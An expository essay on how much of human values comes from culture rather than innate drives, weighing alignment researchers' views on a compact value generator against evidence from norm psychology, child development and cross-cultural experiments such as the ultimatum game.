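# How much of human values comes from culture rather than innate drives

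## The claim that culture carries most of human values

A person's values are what they treat as worth pursuing, or as right and wrong, as shown by their judgement, motivation and conduct. Psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have long asked how much of these values is innate and how much comes from other people. The question is now also a practical one in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want. Some alignment researchers hold that human values grow from a small set of innate drives plus a general learning process, so a fairly short description could capture whatever produces them. The objection is that most of the content of human values is in norms, languages and institutions, which children get from other people.

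Boyd and Richerson conclude in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* that predicting how people will behave requires some knowledge of their cultural milieu. Marriage is one example. They report that Tibetan women often have two or three husbands, and Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, mentions cousin marriage as something that a norm may prescribe or forbid. To predict what a stranger thinks about marrying a first cousin, the useful facts are the stranger's country, century and religion, and perhaps the family's customs about property. Boyd and Richerson count inbreeding avoidance among the well-documented human adaptations, so marriage to a sibling will probably repel the stranger, but even a complete list of human drives would not settle the question of cousins. The stranger's genome would help mainly by indicating where the stranger's ancestors lived.

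### Drives, norms and culture

An innate drive, such as hunger, is a motivation or reward signal whose basic form the genome builds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* distinguishes innate traits from heritable ones. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that is associated with genetic variation. An innate drive that everybody had in exactly the same strength would therefore show no heritability.

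A norm is a shared rule about what people should do, which they uphold by approval, disapproval or punishment. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, whose account Heyes takes as her starting point, add that people follow norms for their own sake and that a norm can exist without a law to back it. Norms overlap with values but are not the same, since someone can know that the neighbours condemn cousin marriage and not care. The norm becomes one of that person's values when they start to treat cousin marriage as wrong.

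Culture is harder to define. Evolutionary theorists often describe it as information that people acquire through social learning. In *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, Nettle and Heintz object that this definition is both too broad and too narrow. If you tell your partner which compartment of the fridge holds the cheese, the definition counts that as culture, though nobody would call it a cultural belief. It also leaves out the fact that people in Japan sit closer to the ground than Europeans, because they do so as a result of lower chairs and didn't learn it from others. Nettle and Heintz prefer to define culture as beliefs, practices or representations that are widespread in one population, different from those of other populations, and fairly stable over time.

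Their definition suits an anthropologist who wants to know how one people differs from another, but it works less well for a question about quantities of information, because it would exclude a teaching that every society handed down. A better definition of culture for that question is information that affects behaviour and that a person gets from other people, directly or through things they have made. The last clause covers the low chairs. It also covers the cheese, which does little harm because people aren't born knowing where the cheese is either.

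The generator of human values is everything that produces a person's values: innate drives, the learning process, culture and other experience. A generator is compact if describing it takes much less information than describing the values it produces, in the way that a few lines of code can draw an endlessly detailed figure.

### The case for a compact generator

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of online essays, gives one of the fullest statements of the compact view. It relies on Alex Turner's argument that genes cannot write most human values directly into the brain. Turner begins with an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees. The trained network may well contain a concept of a tree, but before training the engineer cannot know where in the network that concept will form or how the network will encode it, and so cannot attach a reward to it. Turner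 argues that the same limit applies to the genome. A child learns what death is, but genes cannot specify beforehand which neurons will encode the idea, so they cannot build a circuit that fires at the thought of death and makes it frightening. The same goes for thoughts about one's family or about cheating on a partner.

Sensory signals, by contrast, arrive at predictable places, so a circuit attached to the retina could respond to something like a cute face and release a reward. Turner infers that genes specify the learning machinery and some fairly simple reward circuits, and that abstract values arise from learning. As evidence, he cites people blind from birth, whose brains develop a markedly different layout. Their concept of a person presumably forms in an unusual place, yet they care about other people, so a circuit that checks one fixed location can hardly be the reason they care.

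Imprinting shows one way around the obstacle. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother. A crude innate detector, active at the right moment, ties a drive to something the bird has yet to learn about. Turner gives only a few per cent to the possibility that genes reach several interesting human concepts directly, which looks overconfident to anyone impressed by imprinting. But a detector of this kind takes little information to specify. If the human brain turned out to have many of them, "inaccessible" would be too strong a word, though the generator might still be compact.

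Pope and Turner hold that values are context-dependent influences on decisions, which they call shards, and that these develop through learning from the rewards produced by crude, genetically built circuitry. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, uses friendship as an example. When a friend smiles, the smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. After enough repetitions, the friend's presence alone inclines the person to spend more time together.

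Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, holds a similar view but lists more drives. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes an innate reward function in which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and dozens of other things are good or bad. He argues in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that people keep learning from these rewards throughout life. He also argues there, against critics such as the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, that learned values are compatible with heritable differences between people.

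One item on Byrnes's list is especially relevant here. He calls it Approval Reward, and its neural basis is still a hypothesis. People feel good when someone is paying attention to them and seems pleased, and the effect spreads to cases where they only imagine what that person would think. Byrnes argues that this makes people pick up local norms, take pride in following them even when unobserved, and shun those who break them. The same drive would make a father ashamed of a match between cousins in one town and proud to have arranged it in another. The drive explains why he cares about the rule, but we couldn't work out which rule he holds from the drive alone.

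So the compact view, at least in Byrnes's version, already has a place for culture. Its proponents and critics disagree about whether cultural norms are a minor input, something that drives and learning would produce again anyway, or most of what there is to know about human values.

### The objection in five steps

Beren Millidge, who writes on neuroscience and machine learning, argues the critics' position strongly in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023). He proposes that values are primarily social constructions, which exist in the brain as webs of association between linguistic concepts. These webs are only loosely coupled to innate drives, and people learn them mostly from the language around them, much as a language model learns from text. On his account, food, water and shelter bring strong rewards, but once a person has these, innate signals become sparse and leave much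 undetermined, and learned concepts take over as goals. Millidge calls the proposal speculative and "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects", but the case against a generator without culture does not depend on his neuroscience.

1. Values differ between societies and between periods.
2. People hand these differences down; neither genes nor local circumstances produce them afresh.
3. What people hand down is large compared with the innate part.
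4. Nobody could regenerate it from the innate part alone.
5. A generator without culture is therefore incomplete.

A generator without culture is missing something if people hand down even a few values that nobody could rederive. The claim that culture carries most human values is needed only for the stronger conclusion that the generator is missing most of the content.

The least disputed step in the argument is that values differ. Heyes reports a broad consensus that every society has norms and that their content is highly diverse. Most societies forbid killing and assault and encourage sharing, but they vary widely in how much harm they tolerate, especially towards women and outsiders, and in how much help they expect from whom. Norms therefore differ more clearly in their scope and detail than in their broad themes. Byrnes cites the swing in American opinion on gay marriage as an example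 of values changing over time.

Moral differences between societies can arise without any teaching or imitation. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, imagined jukeboxes that all hold the same records but select among them according to local conditions, so that all those in Brazil play one tune and all those in England another. They called such differences evoked culture, as opposed to transmitted culture, which consists of differences that exist because people learned different things from their predecessors. If moral differences were all evoked, the innate part of human values would already contain every variant, and experience would only select among them.

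Nettle and Heintz point out that Tooby and Cosmides called the jukebox an unrealistically extreme thought experiment. Real cases mix innate responses with learned practices. A food shortage might make a whole community more careful with resources at once, but its members would preserve food using methods they had learned from others. The informative comparisons are between neighbouring peoples who share a landscape but follow different rules, and between children who grow up in their ancestors' society and relatives who grow up elsewhere.

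Boyd and Richerson use kayaks to illustrate how much people hand down. A well-read adult left on an arctic beach with driftwood and sealskins would almost certainly fail to make a decent kayak, but Inuit, Yupik and Aleut people made them for at least 80 generations. Boyd and Richerson conclude that the design information was in their brains, not their genes. By contrast, they expect that baboons moved from the Okavango wetlands to the Namibian desert would soon live much as the local baboons do, because most of what a baboon needs to know is built in.

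Knowing how to build a kayak is a skill, however, and a people could inherit many skills but few values. For norms, Boyd and Richerson argue that it is difficult to try out two family systems and compare the results, so people mostly adopt the one they find. This explains why people would copy norms faithfully, but not how much they copy. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer's work on the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon, which Boyd and Richerson describe, suggests that the amount could be small. A Fang child who learns that ghosts are sentient beings doesn't need to be taught that ghosts can see and have desires, because the child can infer this from an ordinary understanding of minds. A marriage rule might work the same way. It takes few words to state, and much of what it means to those who hold it, including the shame and the sense of kinship, may be innate. Settling the question would require estimating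 how much information comes from culture and how much is innate.

The evidence against regeneration is mostly historical. Nettle and Heintz argue that interaction between people makes culture path-dependent, so two communities with an apparently trivial difference can sustain dramatically different traditions a few decades later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, make a related argument in *Human Values Are Contingent*. They write that predicting modern values from early humans on the savannah would require predicting how culture would develop, as well as that it would exist. Their example is the abolition of slavery, in which the Christian belief that God made all human beings played a large part. They would like to think that humanity could have come to believe in the equal worth of persons some other way, but they doubt it. Because history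 ran only once, the example shows how people came to that belief but can't settle whether they could have done so differently.

However, Nettle and Heintz expect traditions to drift over many rounds of transmission towards forms that suit human minds, so that languages become learnable and moral systems acceptable. A population that started from nothing might therefore develop a recognisably human morality that differs from ours in most details. Whether a generator without culture is too incomplete therefore depends on its purpose. It lacks the essential fact for predicting the stranger's view of cousin marriage, but it lacks much less if the aim is to produce a morality that some human community might have developed.

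### English and the capacity for language

Language is a good comparison because its innate and learned parts are easy to tell apart. Any normal child can learn a language, but no one is born speaking English. A complete account of the human capacity for language would include a lot about what all languages have in common but no English vocabulary. Children who share no language can invent a new one together, but it will not be English. Nettle and Heintz describe language acquisition as both kinds of culture at once, because shared mechanisms respond to the speech around every child, and the language that results depends entirely on whose speech it is. On the cultural view, the drives and the learning process correspond to the capacity for language, and a particular society's morality corresponds to English.

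The comparison with vocabulary overstates culture's role in one respect. People have almost no innate preference for calling a dog "dog" or "chien", but they have strong feelings about food, sex, children and pain, and norms that offend those feelings are harder to sustain. Boyd and Richerson mention the Shakers, a celibate American sect that failed to recruit enough followers. Innate drives probably restrict moral codes more than they restrict vocabularies, and each restriction leaves less for culture to supply.

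Researchers also disagree about how much of the ability to learn values is innate. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, discusses proposed adaptations that support culture, such as learning biases and emotional mechanisms that let people take on local values quickly. Heyes thinks that genes supply only general-purpose processes, common to many species, and that children build the explicit part of their ability to handle norms through social interaction. If she is right, culture provides some of the ability to learn norms as well as the norms themselves, and the innate part is smaller than even Byrnes supposes.

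### Three claims about culture

People who argue about this often switch between claims of very different strength. There is little doubt that culture affects values, and Byrnes's Approval Reward presupposes it. The claim that culture explains the differences in values between societies could be true even if those differences were slight. If innate drives made all societies agree on every moral question except cousin marriage, and culture explained that one disagreement, culture would still explain very little of their morality.

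The claim that culture carries most of the information in values is about content, including content that everyone shares. It could be true even if culture explained none of the moral differences between societies. Suppose one religion converted the whole world, and every child learned its scriptures and its marriage law. Culture would no longer explain any difference between societies, but the scriptures and the law would still be absent from the genome. A survey of that world would find no variation. Cross-cultural surveys are therefore direct evidence about what explains moral differences, but only indirect evidence about how much of the information in values is in culture rather than the genome.

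## How people acquire values from others

A norm becomes a value only when it starts to affect what a person wants, feels ashamed of or holds against other people. Psychologists have proposed several ways this might happen, some of which rely much more on innate mechanisms than others.

### A mechanism for norms

Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, propose that people have two innate mechanisms for norms. The first detects signs in other people's behaviour that a rule is in force, infers the rule, and passes it to the second. The second stores the rules, detects violations, and motivates people to obey the rules and punish those who break them. Acquisition begins early in life and people can't turn it off, though it may gradually shut down after adolescence. On this model, a child adopted into another society would learn that society's marriage rules and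 feel as strongly about them as anyone born there.

Sripada and Stich need to show that people obey norms and punish violators for the sake of the norm, not for some other benefit. Their everyday examples include tipping at a roadside restaurant that one will never visit again. The best experimental evidence they cite is a study by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, who put 240 people into groups of four and gave each player 20 units of money. Every unit a player invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four members. If everyone invested everything, each player earned 32 units, but a player who kept the money while the other three invested everything earned 44. Players could then pay one unit to take three away from another player. The groups changed after every round and everyone was anonymous, so a player gained nothing by punishing a free-rider. Over six rounds, 84.3 per cent of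 the players punished at least once, and about a third did so five times or more.

These players were old enough to have learned from others that cheats deserve punishment, so the experiment can't show that the motive is innate. For evidence that it is, Sripada and Stich rely on children. Adults teach children that hitting babies is wrong, but they seldom teach them to be angry with people who hit babies, and children are angry anyway. Some of Sripada and Stich's other evidence weakens this argument. To explain how children learn the rules, they cite the psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards, who analysed records of children's misdeeds from a class of toddlers in New York State and from a Luo-speaking community in Kenya. In both places children received repeated instructions, commands and threats. A child who has heard many threats has been taught something about how to treat rule-breakers, even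 if nobody presented it as a lesson.

Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, hold a similar view, called norm psychology. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* describes such accounts as combining intrinsic motives to conform to norms and enforce them with rules of thumb for learning, such as a bias towards copying prestigious people. Carruthers explains why such a bias could be useful. It is often hard to see what makes a hunter successful, and the hunter may not know either, so a learner does well to copy both how he strings his bow and what he wears. If an adult first catches their attention in a way that signals teaching, young children copy every step of opening a box, including steps that do nothing, whereas chimpanzees copy only the steps that matter. A learner who copies this way will also accept a norm, such as a marriage rule, without asking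 what it is for.

Norm psychology makes the innate part of the generator larger, because the genome has to supply the mechanisms and the biases. But that part stays the same size whether the mechanisms hold ten rules or ten thousand, and all the rules come from other people. How much people learn from others also depends on how the mind stores a norm, which Sripada and Stich leave open. It might store something like a sentence, or it might store a collection of typical cases, such as stealing from the church collection plate or keeping a deathbed promise, and judge new actions by how closely they resemble these. Stich has suggested that storing cases would explain why moral teaching uses so many myths and parables. If he is right, a rule like "do not marry your cousin" understates what a person has learned, which would consist of years of gossip about particular couples.

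### When children begin to follow norms at a cost

Children start to enforce rules by the age of two or three. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) had an experimenter teach children of these ages a simple game. A puppet, controlled by a second experimenter, then asked to join in and made a mistake. In a control condition, the puppet performed the same action in a context where it broke no rule, to guard against the possibility that children just disliked the action. Children of both ages protested at the mistakes. The three-year-olds in particular spoke as if there were a correct way to play, with remarks such as "No! It does not go like this!"

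These children had no stake in the game and had only just learned it, so the rule can't have been innate. It is less clear what they understood about the rule, and *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) examines how much this procedure can reveal. A two-year-old might object because the puppet has upset a pleasant routine, without thinking that it should have acted differently. Children also give up nothing by correcting a puppet, while many norms require people to make sacrifices.

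*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) tested norms about giving something up for someone else. The study included 255 adults and 833 children aged 4 to 17 in eight societies, which ranged from foragers to residents of large cities. Each participant could keep two rewards, or keep one and give the other to an absent, anonymous peer. Before choosing, participants watched a video of a local adult discussing the options. In the neutral version, the adult said that both were fine. In the other versions, which only children saw before choosing, the adult called the generous option right and the selfish one wrong, or the reverse.

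Adults differed by society, with 54 per cent of the Americans sharing but 20 per cent of the Shuar and the Hadza. In seven societies, the researchers also asked adults which message was more correct. People there shared more if others in their society favoured the generous message, even after the analysis allowed for their own opinion. Among children who saw the neutral video, choices grew closer to those of their own society's adults with age. The resemblance appeared at about age eight and became statistically reliable after about ten. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* cites other studies in which societies begin to diverge at around seven to ten.

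Moral judgements seem to diverge between societies somewhat earlier. Sripada and Stich describe a study by the anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues, which compared Hyde Park in Illinois with Bhubaneswar in India and found that most of the differences between the two communities' moral norms were present by age seven. So there may be a few years in which children know what their society expects but don't yet give something up to do it. This fits an experiment in which German children aged six to nine shared more when researchers told them to share as they thought they ought to than when told to share as they wished.

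House and colleagues argue that societies diverge because children become more willing to follow norms as they get older. In the six societies where they tested all three videos, children shared more after the generous message and less after the selfish one. The effect of the generous message was reliable from about age six or seven. A statistical model in which this responsiveness developed the same way in every society fitted the data better than one in which it developed differently in each. However, the evidence that responsiveness increases with age was borderline for the generous message and absent for the selfish one, so the study's explanation for the divergence is less well supported than its timing.

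Experiments that change who a child spends time with give more direct evidence of other people's influence. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* describes a mentoring programme in middle childhood that made children more generous and helpful than a control group, probably because of their attachment to a generous adult. The difference was still present two years later, even though the change in the children's company was fairly small. The study doesn't show what the children learned from the mentor or how they learned it.

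### How new things become rewarding

In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) try to identify the learning processes involved. They distinguish knowledge of what leads to what, such as where to find chocolate, from the value a person puts on the outcome, and ask how culture changes that value. Some outcomes, including food, water, sex, pain and certain social and intellectual rewards, are valuable or unpleasant from birth, and Rigoli and Lennon assume that these are the same in every culture. They describe three ways that all other outcomes acquire their value.

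In direct conditioned reinforcement, something neutral becomes valuable because it regularly comes before an innate reward. In one experiment, researchers showed rats a visual cue before giving them sugar water, then put the rats off the sugar water by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue. They no longer wanted the sugar water, so they must have wanted the cue for itself. Rigoli and Lennon apply this to French serfs in the High Middle Ages. Serfs who at first obeyed only to avoid their lord's punishment would have learned to treat obedience as good in itself.

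Vicarious conditioned reinforcement works the same way, except that the learner watches someone else get the reward or punishment. Children who saw other children receive a reward after a visual cue were later more likely to do things that made the cue appear. In a village, stories can have the same effect, because a child can learn from a tale about disobedience without suffering the consequences.

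The remaining route, imitative incentive learning, needs no innate reward. In one experiment, children aged three to five received a plastic disc whenever they answered correctly, but the discs made no difference to how well they did. They then saw other children receiving discs but couldn't see what those children were doing to earn them. After that, the prospect of a disc improved their performance. Rigoli and Lennon infer that the children took the others to want discs and began to want them too. They suggest that people adopt wants mainly from those who seem similar, skilled or high in status. Medieval serfs, for example, would have copied other serfs because nobles seemed too different to be worth imitating.

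The evidence for this route is weaker than the evidence from rats. The disc experiment had no step comparable to spoiling the sugar water, so the children may have wanted discs as a means to something else, such as looking successful. Rigoli and Lennon acknowledge a similar uncertainty about prestige. When someone copies a celebrity's haircut, nobody knows whether they have come to like the haircut or only hope it will make other people like them.

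Some of the values people learn from others depend more on copying than others do. A lord with a whip could probably teach serfs obedience anywhere, so that value depends largely on innate aversions and the lord's power. Wanting a plastic disc, however, depends on other people wanting it. If imitation can create new ends, a society can hand down almost anything as a value, even something unconnected with food, pain or sex.

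Carruthers describes a more direct route, in which people come to feel that something is good because they believe it is. He compares this to the placebo effect. People enjoy a wine more if they think it was expensive, and clean air smells unpleasant to them if they expect body odour. Telling children that an invented group called "Squarefaces" was good and another called "Thinfaces" was bad changed their attitudes, but pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things didn't. This result counts against the view that people acquire values mostly through conditioning. On Carruthers's account, a child who learns that one must not marry a cousin comes to believe that doing so would be bad, and the belief produces aversion. Other people's approval and disapproval then strengthen the aversion.

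### Millidge's account and two replies

Millidge, who proposes that values are mostly social constructions, also thinks that concepts come before rewards. In his account, the brain learns a model of the world by predicting its own sensory input, and for a child much of that input is other people talking. People talk constantly about who behaved well or badly, and parents give explicit instruction. The child learns concepts such as honesty or a shameful marriage because they help predict what people will say and do. At this stage the child can predict that an aunt will condemn a marriage between cousins without personally feeling anything about it.

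People develop feelings about a concept after they learn it. Words like "good" and "right" already have pleasant associations, which spread to whatever people regularly mention alongside them. Praise and blame strengthen these associations until the brain's reward system responds to the concept itself. Millidge thinks this also explains why political opinions with no logical connection so often go together. Someone who approves of one position keeps hearing it mentioned with another, and some of the approval carries over.

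On this account, the innate part needs only a few basic rewards and a powerful way of learning by prediction, so it could be very small. Culture would provide the concepts and most of the information about which ones are good. Millidge concludes that an AI trained on similar data should form similar concepts of value.

Millidge supposes that innate rewards become sparse once people have food and shelter. Byrnes objected that people who are neither hungry nor cold still care about their social status, and he puts impressing one's friends in the same category as eating when hungry. If he is right, innate rewards operate all day in anyone who has company. Millidge agreed that status is directly rewarding but replied that people pursue it by living up to whatever their society values, so the same drive can lead to very different conduct in different places. Byrnes says something similar about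 approval. They disagree more about how many drives the genome has to specify than about where the content of a norm comes from.

Byrnes also doubted that words have any special role, because a person may value only one of a word's two meanings, and some people have trouble putting their values into words. Millidge largely conceded the point. He said that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general, although he still thinks that language does much to shape them. This allows a larger role for what children learn by watching, as they did with the plastic discs. Culture could still supply the content of values, but a record of everything people had said would miss part of it.

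The AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit suggested that ideas compete for people's attention, and that the ones that spread may simply be good at spreading. The values people state might then reflect which ideas spread well and reveal little about what those people care about. Kulveit suspects that such ideas sometimes take over a deeper motive, as when a system of thought redirects a person's compassion into promoting that system. Millidge accepted that this happens but didn't think it was necessarily bad, because any commitment to an outside cause must draw on some motive the person already has.

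Kulveit's objection affects any attempt to measure how much of human values is cultural. Sermons and law books contain a great deal of information, but any of it that never influences what people want or do shouldn't count as part of their values. The sharing experiment suggests that some of it does, since adults gave up a real reward more often where others thought it was right to do so. But the rewards were small, and someone who shares with a stranger in a game may not follow the same principle with an inheritance.

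He also questioned whether learning by prediction is as neutral as Millidge suggests, because what people learn depends on what they pay attention to, which depends on what they want. Millidge conceded that this happens in practice. Innate drives could therefore affect a person's values without containing any of their content, by making a child more interested in some topics, such as marriages, than in others, such as drainage.

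### Is the ability to learn norms itself innate?

Henrich and Carruthers think that much of the machinery for learning norms is innate. Heyes (2023) disputes that this machinery is both specialised for norms and genetically inherited, and attributes norm learning mainly to general-purpose learning and social interaction.

House and colleagues take the similar development of children in different societies as evidence for a universal psychology of norms. This is some evidence, but general learning could produce much the same timetable, because adults everywhere correct children, and children everywhere get better with age at controlling their impulses. Carruthers argues that the link he proposes between belief and feeling is not a by-product of general intelligence. If it were, more intelligent people should show stronger placebo effects, and he knows of no evidence that they do. He admits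 that the literature is somewhat unclear, so this is only weak evidence. He is also unsure whether the link supports the innate side at all, because it works on every kind of value, from food to morality, and is in that sense general-purpose.

Heyes's account does not adequately cover motivation. Responding to critics, she agreed that she had said too little about feeling and about the pressure people feel to conform. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* raises the question of whether the wish to follow norms is a basic motive or comes from something else. Byrnes's Approval Reward is one possible source, since together with ordinary learning abilities it might lead a child to obey norms without any mechanism devoted to them. Byrnes says that social drives and circumstances first led him to want to act with integrity, and that he now feels this wish even when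 he knows nobody will find out.

If people acquire norms using only general learning and a liking for approval, the innate part is about as small as it could plausibly be. Children who grew up without norms around them would then lack some of the ability to learn norms, whereas on Henrich's view they would have the ability but no norms to learn.

A large innate capacity for learning norms would not be evidence that many norms are innate. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since natural selection would have been unlikely to produce an elaborate capacity for learning local rules if those rules had been the same everywhere and the genome could have specified them. Carruthers, who argues for more innate structure than most, describes human nature as "culture-enabling". But if this capacity made some norms easier to learn than others, genes would have some influence on the content of morality,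 even though every child would still have to learn it from someone.

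## How far moral norms differ between societies

House and colleagues found that adults in different societies share differently, and children gradually come to resemble the adults around them. How large such differences are is a separate question from how children acquire them. Many measurements of their size come from games that people play for real money. A game records much less than a long interview, but it shows what people will give up for a norm as well as what they say about it, and researchers can repeat it in places with very different languages and customs.

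### The ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies

In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder. They play once and never learn each other's identity. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. University students, however, most often offer half, and their average offer is between 40 and 45 per cent. They turn down an offer of 20 per cent about half the time.

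Students in Pittsburgh, Tokyo, Jerusalem, Ljubljana and Yogyakarta play the game in much the same way. This could mean that people everywhere have a similar sense of fairness, or only that students are alike. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried the game with the Machiguenga, who live mainly by gardening in the Peruvian Amazon, and they offered much less than students do. A team of field researchers then ran the game in other societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with stakes worth at least a day's wages. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports the results from 564 pairs of players in 15 societies. The table shows seven of these societies.

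| Society | Livelihood | Pairs | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whale hunting and trade | 19 | 57% | – |
| Aché, Paraguay | Gardening and foraging | 51 | 48% | 0 |
| Orma, Kenya | Herding | 56 | 44% | 2 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardening | 30 | 43% | 8 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Gardening | 70 | 37% | 0 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 55 | 33% | 13 |
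| Machiguenga, Peru | Gardening | 21 | 26% | 1 |

In Lamalera the experimenter showed responders invented offers, so there is no comparable figure for refusals.

Proposers did not commonly offer the minimum in any of the 15 societies, and even the Machiguenga gave away about a quarter. Responders' behaviour varied more between societies. The Tsimane accepted every offer, although nearly half were 30 per cent or less, whereas the Hadza refused nine of the 21 offers of 20 per cent or less. Among the Au and the Gnau of New Guinea, some proposers offered more than half, and responders refused these offers about as often as low ones.

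Several of these patterns resemble local customs. In Au and Gnau villages, anyone who accepts a large gift owes the giver, who may demand repayment at an awkward moment, so people often refuse such gifts. The Lamalerans hunt whales in large crews and divide each catch by a fixed scheme. Dividing their stake, which was worth ten days' wages, may have felt like dividing a whale. The Hadza share meat but complain about it, and a hunter sometimes waits outside camp until dark to sneak his catch home.

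Researchers made these interpretations after seeing the results, and they could probably have found a custom to fit many other patterns. The Orma are a better case because the players themselves compared the game, in which they contributed to a common fund, to the *harambee*, a collection that households make for a road or a school. They contributed 58 per cent on average.

Henrich and colleagues found that offers were higher in societies where people depend more on cooperating outside the family, and in those with more trade, larger settlements and more complex politics. Together these two measures accounted for 47 per cent of the variance between the societies' average offers. The field researchers ranked the societies subjectively, for most rankings by lining up in order and changing places with their neighbours until nobody needed to move. A player's age, sex, wealth and schooling predicted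 very little about their offer.

A high offer can come from a sense of fairness or from fear of a refusal. The dictator game removes the second motive, because the other player has to take whatever the first one gives. Three of the societies, the Orma, Hadza and Tsimane, played it and gave averages of 31, 20 and 32 per cent respectively. Students usually average between 20 and 30 per cent, but their most common gift is nothing, whereas few or none of the players in these three societies gave nothing. Whether students look more generous than the Tsimane therefore depends on the game.

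### Markets, religion and community size

Henrich (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, reports a second round of experiments, which he and 13 colleagues ran with 2,148 people in 15 populations, five of which had taken part before. This time the team measured involvement in markets by the percentage of its calories that a household bought rather than grew, hunted or caught. This was zero among the Hadza and 100 per cent in Missouri and in Accra, Ghana.

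People played the ultimatum game, the dictator game and a third-party punishment game. In the third, a bystander receives a sum equal to half the stake and can spend a fifth of that sum to punish an ungenerous player. If the stake is $100 and the first player gives away only $10, the bystander can spend $10 of their $50 to reduce that player's takings from $90 to $60.

In all three games, people gave more in communities that bought more of their food, by roughly 2 to 3.4 percentage points of the stake for each extra 20 percentage points of food bought. In the dictator and ultimatum games, Christians and Muslims also gave about 6 to 10 points more than people who followed a local religion or none. The researchers' model predicts that dictator-game gifts would be about 23 points higher in a fully market-based society with a world religion than in a subsistence society with a local one. The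 actual averages ranged from 26 to 47 per cent, a difference of about the same size.

The evidence for the link with religion is weak. Only about a tenth of the participants did not belong to a world religion, they were unevenly spread around the world, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for continent. The link with markets remained after that check and several others. But nobody assigned people to live with or without markets, so markets could have encouraged fairness towards strangers or grown because of it.

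People in larger communities punished more. According to the model, people in a settlement of 50 would most often accept any offer, while those in a settlement of 5,000 would most often punish any offer below half. Henrich argues that gossip and reputation can keep people in line in a small community but work less well as it grows, so more people have to be willing to punish offenders even at a loss to themselves.

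He concludes that people in small communities without markets or world religions show relatively little concern about fairness towards strangers. An anonymous game removes everything people normally use to work out what they owe somebody, such as kinship, friendship or rank. A Hadza man who gives a stranger very little may still have demanding obligations to his brother-in-law. The results are good evidence that societies differ in how far fairness extends, which is also where Heyes finds much of the diversity in norms. They are weak evidence about fairness within a family or camp.

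### Punishing people who contribute more

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) looked for differences among people who ought to be much more alike than members of different small-scale societies. They studied 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, who were similar in age and mostly middle class. The students played Fehr and Gächter's game, in which players invest in a common project and can then pay to punish each other. The payoffs were the same as in the original, but each group of four stayed together for ten rounds. The students also played ten rounds in which they couldn't punish anyone.

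In every city, students paid to punish people who had invested less than the punisher, and the cities differed only slightly in this. The cities differed much more in how harshly students punished people who had invested as much as the punisher or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was mildest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and harshest in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, students punished cooperative members as severely as free-riders.

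Cooperation was lower where antisocial punishment was more common, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities. Students in Boston invested 90 per cent of their money on average, compared with 29 per cent in Athens. The option to punish raised investment in 11 cities but made no clear difference in the other five. In earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe, it had always increased cooperation.

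Playing ten rounds with the same people probably widened the gap. Groups that invested a lot at first tended to keep doing so, and in many of the cities, students who had just been punished were more likely to punish cooperative members in the next round. In the rounds without punishment, investments averaged 47 per cent in Boston and 32 per cent in Athens, and were lowest in Melbourne. A modest difference in how students reacted to being punished could therefore have grown into a large difference in cooperation.

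Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where survey respondents were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. But in each of 81 countries, respondents on average leaned towards condemning such cheating. On a scale from 1 (fully justified) to 10 (never justified), the national averages were between 6.75 and 9.81.

It's also unclear whether antisocial punishment expresses a norm. Herrmann and colleagues think revenge explains much of it, and they mention other possible motives, including resentment of people who seem too good and a wish to finish ahead of everyone else. People can take revenge without thinking it right, so a student in Muscat who punished a generous partner might have condemned another student for doing the same.

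### How much intentions matter

Games about money cover only a small part of morality. In *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) studied blame by telling people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones short stories about theft, poisoning, bodily harm and broken food taboos. The culprit acted either on purpose or by accident. Listeners judged how bad the act was, what others would think of the culprit, and whether the culprit deserved reward or punishment.

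The societies differed substantially in how much intentions and mitigating circumstances affected these judgements, and in some cases intentions made no difference. The most unusual answers came from Yasawa, in Fiji, where people rated deliberate and accidental acts about the same. Anthropologists have reported norms against speculating about other people's reasons in that part of the Pacific. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the importance of intentions in large industrial societies may come from fairly recent cultural norms rather than anything built into moral judgement.

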